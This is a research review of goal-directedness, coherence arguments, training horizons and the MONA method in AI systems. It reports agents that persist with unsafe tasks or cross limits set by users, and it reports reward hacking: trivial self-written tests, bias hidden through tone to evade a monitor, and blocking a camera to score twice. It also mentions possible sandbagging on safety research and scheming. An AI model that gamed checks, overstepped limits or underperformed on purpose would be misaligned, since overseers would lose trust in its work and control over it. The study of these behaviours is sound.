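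The best-fitting goal may also be narrower than the real one. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid and computed the best policy for each size. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares. Its score for the real goal fell as the target grew, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the policy looked exactly like one aimed only at the nearest squares.

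This is partly why Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A tennis player may aim to win, or to win by a certain margin or within a certain time, and no general method separates a goal from its more specific versions. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about may behave alike. On their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

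The number does depend on the chosen model, but an investigator can still learn a lot by changing the circumstances. If someone holds a candle under a thermostat's sensor in a cold room, the heater will shut off, which shows that the thermostat responds to the sensor's temperature, not the room's. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that interventions might separate real goals from ones that happen to fit the usual conditions.

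### What language models score

Computing this score for a large system may be intractable, and there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use a different definition. They ask how far a model uses its capabilities to achieve the goal in its prompt:

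GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the average result the model would get if it used its capabilities fully. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it can measure each block as often as it likes, with some error each time. Suppose random pairs average 15 centimetres, and the model averages 16.5 but would average 17 if it measured as carefully as it could. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. Because R* depends on the model's own capabilities, a weak model can score 1 if it uses them fully.

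To estimate R*, the researchers tested each skill separately. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a note that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each block once. The team tested eight models in March and April 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

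These scores concern only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursues its given goal weakly, or that another goal competes with it.

*Just Do It!?* (2025) later found a different fault in computer-use agents, which operate a computer on a user's behalf. It measured "blind goal-directedness", the tendency to continue with a task when it is unsafe, unreliable or impossible. On average, the models showed it in 80.8% of cases. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, 63.3%, while GPT-5 was among the models at 84.4% or more. Some small models seldom carried out the harmful tasks, but only because they weren't capable enough.

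*ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 tasks, each in one version with a boundary set by the user and one without. Depending on the model, agents crossed the boundary in an estimated 13% to 66% of the runs that had one, and a model's capability did not determine how well it kept to the limits. An agent that crosses a boundary to finish the user's task is still pursuing the user's goal, but it does not follow part of the instruction. This does not amount to having a goal of its own, but it is enough to cause some of the harm that ideal-agent arguments predict.

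None of these tests looks inside the model, but Arghal and colleagues did so with the open model GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated small mazes. From its internal activity they decoded a rough map that included its own position and the goal, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. They could therefore judge its choices against what it represented as well as against the true layout.

The model also tended to go for keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked its way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In mazes with no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key. Nobody had told it to collect keys. It may have had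 a weak goal of collecting them, or it may have learned from its training text that keys in puzzles are usually there for a reason. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could make the key take extra steps to reach and see whether the model still goes for it.

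## Whether selection removes inconsistent preferences

The maze model's habit of collecting useless keys made it slightly less likely to reach its goal, so further training on such mazes would probably weaken the habit. Many people expect selection to remove inconsistent preferences in the same way, because these can also make an agent do worse.

The standard demonstration is the money pump. A hospital uses an AI purchasing agent that prefers supplier C to supplier A, B to C, and A to B. It holds a contract with A. A broker offers to swap this for a contract with C, then to swap that for one with B, and the agent accepts both times. Then the broker offers the original contract back for $10. The agent prefers A to B, so it pays, and it ends up with its original contract and $10 less. The broker can repeat the offers until the agent runs out of money.

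The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) uses arguments of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. He finds them compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, and weaker for continuity. But he is asking what rationality requires, whereas a selection process responds only to losses that actually happen.

### When the loss affects the score

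Selection removes circular preferences only if the offers come in the right order, the loss is large enough to affect the score, and removing the inconsistency is easier than working around it.

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 contracts a year and meets the full run of offers ten times, losing a total of $100. If ranking all the suppliers consistently takes an extra two cents of computing per contract, a consistent agent spends $200 to save $100, and a process that rewards low costs will favour the inconsistent agent. Even if consistency were free, the loss of one cent per contract would be hard to detect when contracts differ by hundreds of dollars.

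A broker who noticed the pattern could make the offers 1,000 times a year, and the loss would rise to $10,000. Even then, the agent wouldn't need consistent preferences. It could refuse to return to any supplier it had left within the past month, which would keep its losses small without changing its circular preferences. The rule might occasionally make the agent miss a good deal, but it requires only a short list of past suppliers. The third premise of the selection argument is therefore doubtful here, because a simple rule may protect the agent as well as coherence would.

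### Committees without a single ranking

An agent can also lack a utility function without having circular preferences. It may have no preference between two options but not be indifferent between them.

The delivery robot could have two modules, one that ranks routes by time and one that ranks them by battery charge. It would change its planned route only if the new one were better by one standard and no worse by the other.

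| Route | Minutes | Charge used |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 4 | 6% |
| Flat corridor | 6 | 4% |
| Ramp with a detour | 5 | 7% |

The robot prefers the ramp to the ramp with a detour, but it has no preference between the flat corridor and either of them. If it were indifferent between the flat corridor and the ramp with a detour, it would prefer the ramp without the detour to the flat corridor. It doesn't, because the charge module still ranks the flat corridor above the ramp.

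Wentworth asked what utility function the world's financial markets have. Markets are hard to exploit, so a loose reading of coherence arguments implies that they maximize one. As he recounts in *Why Not Subagents?*, his earlier post *Why Subagents?* argued that a market of utility-maximizing traders cannot be exploited, yet does not itself maximize a utility function. Its preferences are incomplete, and where it ends up depends on the path it took. He argued that one can view any inexploitable system with incomplete preferences as a committee of utility maximizers, or subagents.

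Writers on AI risk often say coherence theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley went through the theorems cited for this claim and concluded that none of them states it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't mention losses. If he is right, the summary of coherence theorems that Wentworth used in *Selection Theorems* needs extra premises.

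One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that, by the same reasoning, there are no voting impossibility theorems. Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting method meets a short list of reasonable conditions, also rests on assumptions that nobody has proved to hold universally. Thornley replied that he was using earlier authors' definition of a coherence theorem.

Another reply tries to supply the missing premises with money pumps, which penalize circular preferences. An exploiter can also move an agent that has no preference between two options in whichever direction is useful, since the agent won't object. For example, a dispatcher could move the robot from the ramp to the flat corridor, and then to the ramp with a detour. The robot would lose a minute and one percent of its charge for nothing.

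This works only if the robot accepts any swap it has no objection to. The committee's stricter rule keeps the robot on the ramp, so the dispatcher gains nothing.

But Thornley pointed out that the strict rule fails in the reverse case. The robot is now due to take the ramp with a detour. The dispatcher will offer the flat corridor and then, only if the robot accepts, the ramp. The robot turns down the flat corridor and so is never offered the ramp, although both modules prefer the ramp to the ramp with a detour.

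An agent that considers the two offers together avoids both losses. In either case, all three routes are open to it. It rules out the ramp with a detour, because the ramp without one is better by both standards, and can pick either of the other two without deciding how many minutes a percent of charge is worth. But it must foresee the second offer or remember what it has already given up.

Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even when one would no longer prefer its later steps. The robot's refusal to go from the flat corridor to the ramp with a detour is slightly different, because the robot has no preference between them and so isn't acting against one. And selection depends on whether a policy avoids the loss, regardless of whether the policy is rational.

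A better argument that selection will push committees towards a single ranking is that members who veto each other's changes miss deals that would benefit them all. This is one reason Wentworth revisited his proposal. On Monday, the robot is due to take a flat route, and a ramp would save five minutes but use one percent more charge. The charge module blocks the change. On Tuesday, the robot is due to take a ramp, and a flat route would save five percent of charge but take one minute longer. The time module blocks the change. Accepting both changes would save four minutes and four percent of charge. A committee that makes every deal of this kind ends up trading minutes for charge at one fixed rate, which amounts to maximizing a single utility function.

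Training can set a rate at which an agent trades one goal against another. For example, if trainers give each of a hospital robot's trips a single score, any two trips can be compared, and training discourages the robot from letting one goal veto a choice that would raise the score. But if the score doesn't depend on whether the robot gives way to a nurse or to a porter, its preferences between them can stay incomplete.

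### Inconsistent animals

Natural selection has had far longer than any training run to remove inconsistent preferences, and animals still have them. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (Huneman and Martens, 2017) distinguishes economic rationality (consistent choice) from biological rationality (choice that maximizes fitness). Rufous hummingbirds, for example, prefer the flower with the less variable nectar when choosing between two, but the one with intermediate variability when choosing among three.

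*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms can have circular preferences. At certain doses, they preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can show such a circle even if each member's preferences are consistent. If one worm ranks three smells XYZ, another YZX and a third ZXY, two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The paper rules out this explanation and traces the inconsistency to effects inside single sensory neurons.

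*Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that male fruit flies, by contrast, ranked females from a diverse set of inbred lines in one consistent order, and that males produced more offspring by following it. The ranking stayed largely the same when the researchers impaired the flies' sight or their chemical senses. A male's choice of mate directly affects how many offspring he has, so one would expect selection to be effective here.

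Some inconsistency may persist because, as Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, an animal often loses almost nothing by departing from the best choice. They also note that the way an animal makes decisions may prevent selection from reaching the best choice. A quick rule that makes a few mistakes can beat a slow one that makes none. Hummingbirds may choose inconsistently simply because they evolved to choose between two flowers at a time. Huneman and Martens warn that such explanations are too easy to come up with, because one can always suppose that an odd choice is a side effect of making good choices elsewhere.

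Separate research concludes that an animal making the best possible choices can look inconsistent. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed how this can happen when an option serves as insurance. A well-fed animal may do best to avoid a dangerous but rich feeding site, but knowing it can fall back on that site lets it take fewer risks elsewhere. So an option can affect which of two others is better, even if the animal never uses it.

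In 2014, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston extended the result to animals that just maximize their rate of energy gain, whatever their current reserves. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives two conditions for the result: current options indicate what will be available soon, and the options don't all take the same time to handle.

Huneman and Martens give a simplified example with three foods. Food A provides 20 units of energy and takes 20 minutes to eat, B provides 8 and takes 5 minutes, and C provides 18 and takes 10 minutes. A and C disappear within a minute, whether or not the animal eats them. B stays available, but only if it was there at the start. The animal has 20 minutes, and these are the totals it can reach:

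| Available at the start | Eat A first | Eat B first | Eat C first | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 32 | – | B |
| B and C | – | 32 | 34 | C |
| A and C | 20 | – | 18 | A |
| A, B and C | 20 | 32 | 34 | C |

Eating C leaves ten minutes, which is enough for two helpings of B if B is available. Without B, the animal has nothing to eat in that time, so A is better than C. The best choices therefore form a circle, with B over A, C over B, and A over C. Adding B as an option also reverses the choice between A and C.

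In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis answered that the violation is only apparent, because there are really more than three options. "C when B is around" and "C on its own" are different options, worth 34 and 18. When they are counted separately, the animal ranks every option by energy and its preferences are consistent. Huneman and Martens take a similar view.

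Gintis is right about this example, but his answer weakens the argument that selection produces coherence in any testable sense. If an observer may keep dividing the options until the choices fit, no choices can count as inconsistent, which is how Shah could describe a twitching robot as a utility maximizer. Here the division is justified because the two cases lead to different amounts of food, but someone who saw only the choices, and didn't know how the availability of the foods changed, couldn't tell that it was.

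A broker couldn't exploit this animal by repeating the same three meals, because it gets the most energy available each time. An experimenter could still make it lose food by showing it all three foods and removing B as soon as it started on C. The animal would then get 18 units instead of the 20 it could have had from A. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that many laboratory results arise this way, because animals may behave as if the options in a test predict what comes next, when they usually don't. They also note that this can be checked, since animals that depend on patchy, short-lived food, such as nectar feeders, should show stronger biases of this sort than grazers.

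Learning can preserve an outdated value in the same way. When animals choose between two food sources, they consistently pick the one they first found while hungry, even if the other is more profitable. Fawcett and colleagues explain that this makes sense if conditions alternate slowly between rich and poor and the animal can't observe them directly. Hunger then indicates poor conditions, when the right choice matters most.

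Selection can also favour avoiding a gamble when an individual that maximizes its expected gain would be indifferent. Huneman and Martens describe an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha, in which an organism can have five units of energy for certain or an even chance of nine or one, which also averages five. If the number of offspring is proportional to energy and each gambler's luck is independent, gamblers do as well as organisms that take the certain five. But if all gamblers win or lose together, as they might if the outcome depends on the weather, their number multiplies in the long run by √(9 × 1) = 3 per generation, compared with 5 for the others.

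Random choice can even be the best rule when the same chance events affect a whole population. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* analyses a population in which each individual chooses between two actions with an inherited probability, and argues that behaviour can be irrational for the individual but not for the population. For example, suppose an insect's eggs survive only in hollows in dry years and only on high ground in wet years, and it has three surviving offspring if it chooses correctly. Three years in four are dry. Always choosing the hollow gives the highest expected number of offspring, 2.25, but a line that does so dies out in the first wet year. A line whose members each choose the hollow with probability three quarters grows about 1.7-fold a year in the long run.

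Reinforcement learning mostly adds up rewards from many episodes instead of multiplying them across generations, so this pressure is probably much weaker there.

### How consistent language models are

The best-known evidence that AI systems become more coherent is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They repeatedly asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a large set described in words, and fitted a model that assigns each outcome a utility with some random variation. As models became more capable, a single set of utilities predicted their choices better, and circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular. Random choices would make a quarter of triples circular, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

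This is good evidence that more capable models give more consistent answers to such questions, but much weaker evidence that selection against exploitable preferences made them consistent. Probably nobody trained the models on sequences of trades between these outcomes. They may instead have learned a widely shared ranking from text, since most people who write about such things prefer more money to less and more lives saved to fewer.

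The forced choice also hides the preference gaps that Thornley and Wentworth discuss. A model with such a gap between two outcomes still has to name one, and a near-even split in its answers then looks like indifference. A better test, suggested by the robot's routes, is to improve one of the outcomes slightly and see whether the split changes.

Stated preferences may also be a poor guide to what a model does during a long task. Alexander Hägele and colleagues examined behaviour on tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), using the standard split of error into bias and variance. Bias is how far the average result lies from the target, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. Incoherence, in their sense, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

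incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose a robot is told to stop 10 metres along a corridor. If it always stops at 12, its squared bias is 4, its variance is 0 and its incoherence is 0. If it stops at 8 half the time and at 12 the other half, its squared bias is 0, its variance is 4 and its incoherence is 1. A robot that stops equally often at 10 and at 14 has an incoherence of 0.5.

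Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models reasoned and acted, across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. The effect of scale varied by experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers concluded that capable systems might cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal.

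Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a system improves. If training cuts the corridor robot's squared bias from 4 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 2, its total error falls from 8 to 3, but its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Incoherence also differs from having inconsistent preferences, since a system with one fixed goal may try different approaches on different attempts, and some will fail. Still, a system that reliably pursued a goal its developers didn't intend should make errors in the same direction each time, and on these tasks the errors increasingly went in different directions.

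Preferences can also change during a task. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave language-model agents a goal in their instructions and then pressured them towards competing objectives. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some degree. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the text as the text got longer.

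Training can remove this drift only if the trainers score tasks long enough for it to appear. An agent that starts to drift after 100,000 tokens loses no reward on tasks that end after 50,000.

GPT-6 Astra's weaker results on coding tasks that OpenAI described as safety research show how hard inconsistency is to identify, even in a much stronger model. If only the graded items matter, the model treated equivalent work inconsistently, but if the purpose of the work also matters, it may have had a consistent objection to some of it, just as the foraging animal had a consistent reason to take C only when B was there. Describing the same safety task in several ways, with its purpose clear in each, would help separate the two explanations, because a consistent objection should lower the score by about the same amount every time.

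## How far ahead training looks

Training can't remove drift that appears only on tasks longer than the ones it scores. Likewise, it can favour the long horizon that ideal-agent arguments assume only if foresight improves the score soon enough to change an update. Trainers can misjudge how soon that must be.

### Two senses of "episode"

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the familiar unit that ends with a reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time in which outcomes can affect the reward and, through it, the system's parameters.

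If the hospital robot's trainers reward it each evening and reset everything overnight, both kinds of episode last a day. If they also lower Monday's reward when a ward reports on Thursday that a parcel never arrived, they may still call a day an episode, but events up to Thursday now affect the reward for Monday's deliveries. The only sure limit is the end of training. As Carlsmith points out, if training ran from January to July 2023, nothing that happened after July could have influenced it.

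The two can also differ in language models. What the network computes while reading one token remains available when it predicts later ones, so training updates also improve that computation to help later predictions. This happens even though the training software scores each token's prediction separately, which is why one might call each prediction an episode.

A system can't earn reward from outcomes after the incentivized episode. It can still end up with a goal about those outcomes, called a beyond-episode goal, if a goal it learned in training generalizes that far.

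### Giving and taking

In Carlsmith's example, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point of reward for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The same network acts every day. If it always gives, it earns 10 points a day, and if it always takes, it earns 1. But by the time it chooses, the previous day's choice has settled whether it receives a gift, so taking always earns 1 more point that day.

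The simplest policy-gradient method changes the probability of each action according to the reward that followed it. Let p be the probability of giving, and let θ be the parameter that controls it, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After each day, the software changes θ by a small learning rate times the reward times the slope of the log probability of the chosen action. That slope is 1 − p if the agent gave and −p if it took. At p = 0.5, these four cases are equally likely:

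| Yesterday | Today | Reward today | Push on θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave | Takes | 11 | −5.5 |
| Gave | Gives | 10 | +5 |
| Took | Takes | 1 | −0.5 |
| Took | Gives | 0 | 0 |

The average push is −0.25, so the agent becomes less likely to give. A gift of 10 adds 5 to the push if the agent then gives and subtracts 5 if it takes, so the gifts cancel out on average. For any p, the average push is −p(1 − p), so giving declines until it almost disappears. If the software also credited each action with the next day's reward, the average push would be 9p(1 − p), or 2.25 at the start, and the agent would learn to give.

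Many training methods strengthen an action according to how far the reward exceeded expectations, and a day that starts with a gift goes better than expected. Carlsmith wondered whether this might reinforce the policy that produced the gift. In this example it does not, because a gift reinforces whatever the agent does that day, whether it gives or takes. The expected reward at p = 0.5 is 5.5, and subtracting that from every reward changes the four pushes but leaves their average at −0.25.

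The result also doesn't depend on what the agent knows. Even if it understands that giving yields more in the long run, the updates will still make it take.

### Algorithms that learn to give

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the first tests of whether a learning algorithm responds to rewards that its designers meant it to ignore. In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers set the algorithms to count only the current reward, so an algorithm passed if its agents defected.

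Agents trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method passed the test, but agents trained with Q-learning, another common algorithm, sometimes failed. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of the average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In Krueger and colleagues' version, the agent chose at random a tenth of the time.

The giving example shows how these averages can mislead. An agent that has mostly been giving usually receives a gift on the days when it gives, so its average for giving is close to 10. Taking for one day earns 11, but an agent that keeps taking earns 1 a day after that, which lowers its average for taking. The two averages can stay close together because each action tends to follow more of the same action. A policy-gradient update avoids this by comparing actions the current policy might take from the same starting point.

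In 10 of 30 Q-learning runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and cooperation persisted when the researchers extended some runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But this happened only when they gave the agent an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment shows that an algorithm can look further ahead than its settings imply, but it is weak evidence that this happens often.

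Population-based training gave a stronger result. This method trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, and varies settings such as the learning rate. The prisoner's dilemma agents still learned from their current reward alone, but they often cooperated when populations were large. More frequent replacement also made cooperation more common.

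Replacement can favour cooperators even when it happens after every step. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the software copies it over another learner. On the next step, the copy earns 0.5, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −0.5. One step later, both defectors earn −0.5, and the software starts replacing them with copies of cooperators.

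Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary training, although it still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and replacement after every step.

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender that learned to predict which kind of article each user would click. Showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw were more likely to return. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Population-based training, which selected for accuracy, raised accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in the users' interests and in the mix of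 users. Context swapping did not help here, perhaps because the copies of the environment came to differ from one another. They call the model extremely crude. Its users change whatever algorithm trains the recommender, so the experiment shows only that an extra round of selection can speed up the change.

### Outer loops

Population-based training adds an outer loop that selects among systems while each one learns. Carlsmith gives the example of training 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeping the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage, even if each update were based on a single game.

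Developers run a similar loop when they save checkpoints and release the one that scores best. Suppose the hospital trains 20 robots for a month. Each evening, a robot can give up one delivery to clear the corridor, which lets it make ten more deliveries the next day. Updates based on each day's deliveries discourage clearing, but choosing the robot with the most deliveries in the final week favours robots that do it. The final choice can't help if the daily updates have already removed the habit from all 20 robots.

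Carlsmith thinks outer loops may be much weaker than gradient descent. Keeping the best of 1,000 agents is a single selection, equivalent to about ten yes-or-no choices, while gradient descent may adjust all the parameters thousands of times. He considers still looser loops, such as researchers trying out learning algorithms and keeping the ones that work, weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely a system is to scheme.

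That seems reasonable for a single choice among checkpoints. Developers' changes from one model to the next may matter more, because they respond to events over a longer period. If developers change how they train the next model after six months of complaints about the current one, events from those six months help shape the next model, however short its training episodes are. For systems that keep learning while in use, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest predicting motives at a particular time, because selection continues during use.

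Developers can also train a model on text that it or an earlier model wrote. Unlike choosing among checkpoints, this turns what a model writes now into material for many later gradient updates. A pattern that makes a model's answers more likely to enter the next training set can spread even if it slightly lowers current reward. Mallen and Shlegeris's model can accommodate a system that generates its own training data, though the selection may be complicated. The argument for ignoring outer loops is weaker here because gradient descent itself reproduces the pattern in the next model.

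### Collman's objection

Carlsmith first describes the incentivized episode as a unit of time for which we know "by definition" that training doesn't directly pressure the model to care about consequences beyond it. In a comment on the post, Collman objected that we can't know this by definition. A definition can specify which events cause the updates, but what those updates teach the system to care about is an empirical question. Collman suggested calling it the "incentivizing episode" instead.

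Collman's main example is a reward designed to produce concern for the future. Trainers could reward whatever behaviour best indicates that a system cares about events after some time t. With good enough tools for reading a network's internal activity, they could instead reward the patterns that make up that concern. All the updates would happen before t, but the training would still seem to put direct pressure on the system to care about what happens after t.

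Collman argued that how strongly training favors a goal depends on how reliably the goal goes together with reward, not on whether the link is direct. Someone who keeps x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two they control. Training would rarely make a beyond-episode goal strictly necessary, but it can push a system toward one whenever such a goal is more common among systems that score well.

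Carlsmith accepts part of this. A company might want a system that pursues long-term profit, and reward it now for actions that look likely to increase that profit. If the company judges well enough, the system may do best by sincerely pursuing long-term profit. Carlsmith agrees that in such a case it is more natural to say that training directly pressures the system towards the longer-term goal. He still calls the goal beyond-episode because the training updates respond to the company's prediction and not to the profit itself, but he admits that a precise definition may be tricky.

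In Mallen and Shlegeris's causal graph, a motive can gain influence by pursuing something that merely correlates with being selected. On this account, the incentivized episode describes the causes of selection, and Collman is right that those causes alone don't determine which goals selection favours.

Suppose a supervisor rewards the robot each evening for leaving the corridors in good order for the next day's staff. A robot that cares about those staff can do well, and so can one that only wants to impress the supervisor. Their rewards don't depend on what happens the next day, so those events can't lead training to favor one over the other.

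### Limiting the horizon on purpose

If the span of consequences that training takes into account depends on how trainers set up the updates, they can shorten it deliberately. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method for this in *MONA* (2025) to address multi-step reward hacking.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to the rewards that follow it in the episode. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses only the current step's reward and an approval score. A human or model overseer sets this score by judging how useful the step will be later, without waiting to see what happens.

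In Carlsmith's example, an overseer who understands the arrangement could add 5 points whenever the agent gives. Giving would then earn 5 and taking 1, apart from any gift, so the policy-gradient update described earlier would teach the agent to give. The overseer supplies the foresight, which also prevents the agent from learning a long plan just because it happened to work.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. It also needn't be short-sighted in every respect, just as a language model trained to predict the next token can write a coherent paragraph. The theorem that myopic agents need no world model concerns agents whose goals reach only one step ahead, whereas the overseer's approval can reward a step for its place in a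 longer plan.

The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward for passing those tests. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA version earned less measured reward and wrote better code. Both versions used the same reward for each step. They differed only in whether the reward for the code also changed how the model wrote tests.

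In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty by changing its tone. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English applicant. This model's score fell sharply when the researchers switched the nationalities, which shows that its decisions depended on them. The MONA model's score hardly changed.

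The third setting was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera and push in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, rechecked the results for neural-network agents using the original team's released data, then ran small experiments in which trained classifiers took the place of the overseer:

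| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned-approval agent never cheated, but it rarely did the task. Its best run had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so Heath attributes the poor result to too little training. The short training also makes the absence of cheating weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

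MONA depends on approval that isn't based on actual outcomes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision. The agent again learned to express nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it. In the giving example, an overseer who waited until the next day and gave 10 points for each gift that arrived would also lengthen the agent's horizon.

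The trainers also have to choose how many steps ahead the agent optimizes. In the box setting, agents that optimized over more steps were more likely to block the camera, but when the approval was noisy, very short-sighted agents often failed at the task. At some intermediate lengths, the agents did the task without cheating, even with very noisy approval. Each step must also be short enough for an overseer to judge, because MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming setting, the model could still write code that returned the expected answer to each test.

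Short horizons can also reduce performance. A MONA agent would probably never have found AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, because human experts did not see its value at the time. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking in those systems. They proposed it for much more capable systems, whose plans people may not be able to judge.

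MONA also gets less measured reward almost by definition, since ordinary training optimizes the total. Developers who compare training methods by total measured reward will tend to reject MONA, even in cases like the programming task, where it produced better code. Their choices form an outer loop of selection that favours methods optimizing over longer spans.

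## Whether long tasks produce goals that outlast the episode

If developers prefer methods that optimize over longer spans, they will train systems on longer tasks. Skill at long tasks, persistence within a task, and concern for what happens after it are different things, and many people confuse them when they expect such systems to end up caring about the distant future.

Suppose the hospital robot has to restock every ward by Friday evening, and its trainers reward it for each ward it finishes. It is skilled if it usually finishes them all, and persistent if it keeps finding another way when the lift breaks or the store room is locked. On Friday afternoon it has time either to restock the last ward or to repair a trolley that nobody will need until the following week. If it repairs the trolley, it cares about what happens after the job. Skill and persistence raise its reward, but repairing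 the trolley lowers it.

Memory doesn't imply goals that outlast the episode either. A hospital robot could remember every ward's stock for years and still have no preference about next week's stock. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that researchers confuse how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can attend to at once, and whether information lasts from one session to the next.

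### Skill at long tasks

The best-known measure of this skill is METR's 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. Length is the time the task takes a skilled person, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. At five times the speed, an agent would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours, so a training episode built around a "week-long" task could last less than a day.

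METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information that put the length of task models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish at about a working week for a person, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that software can't check. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

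The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

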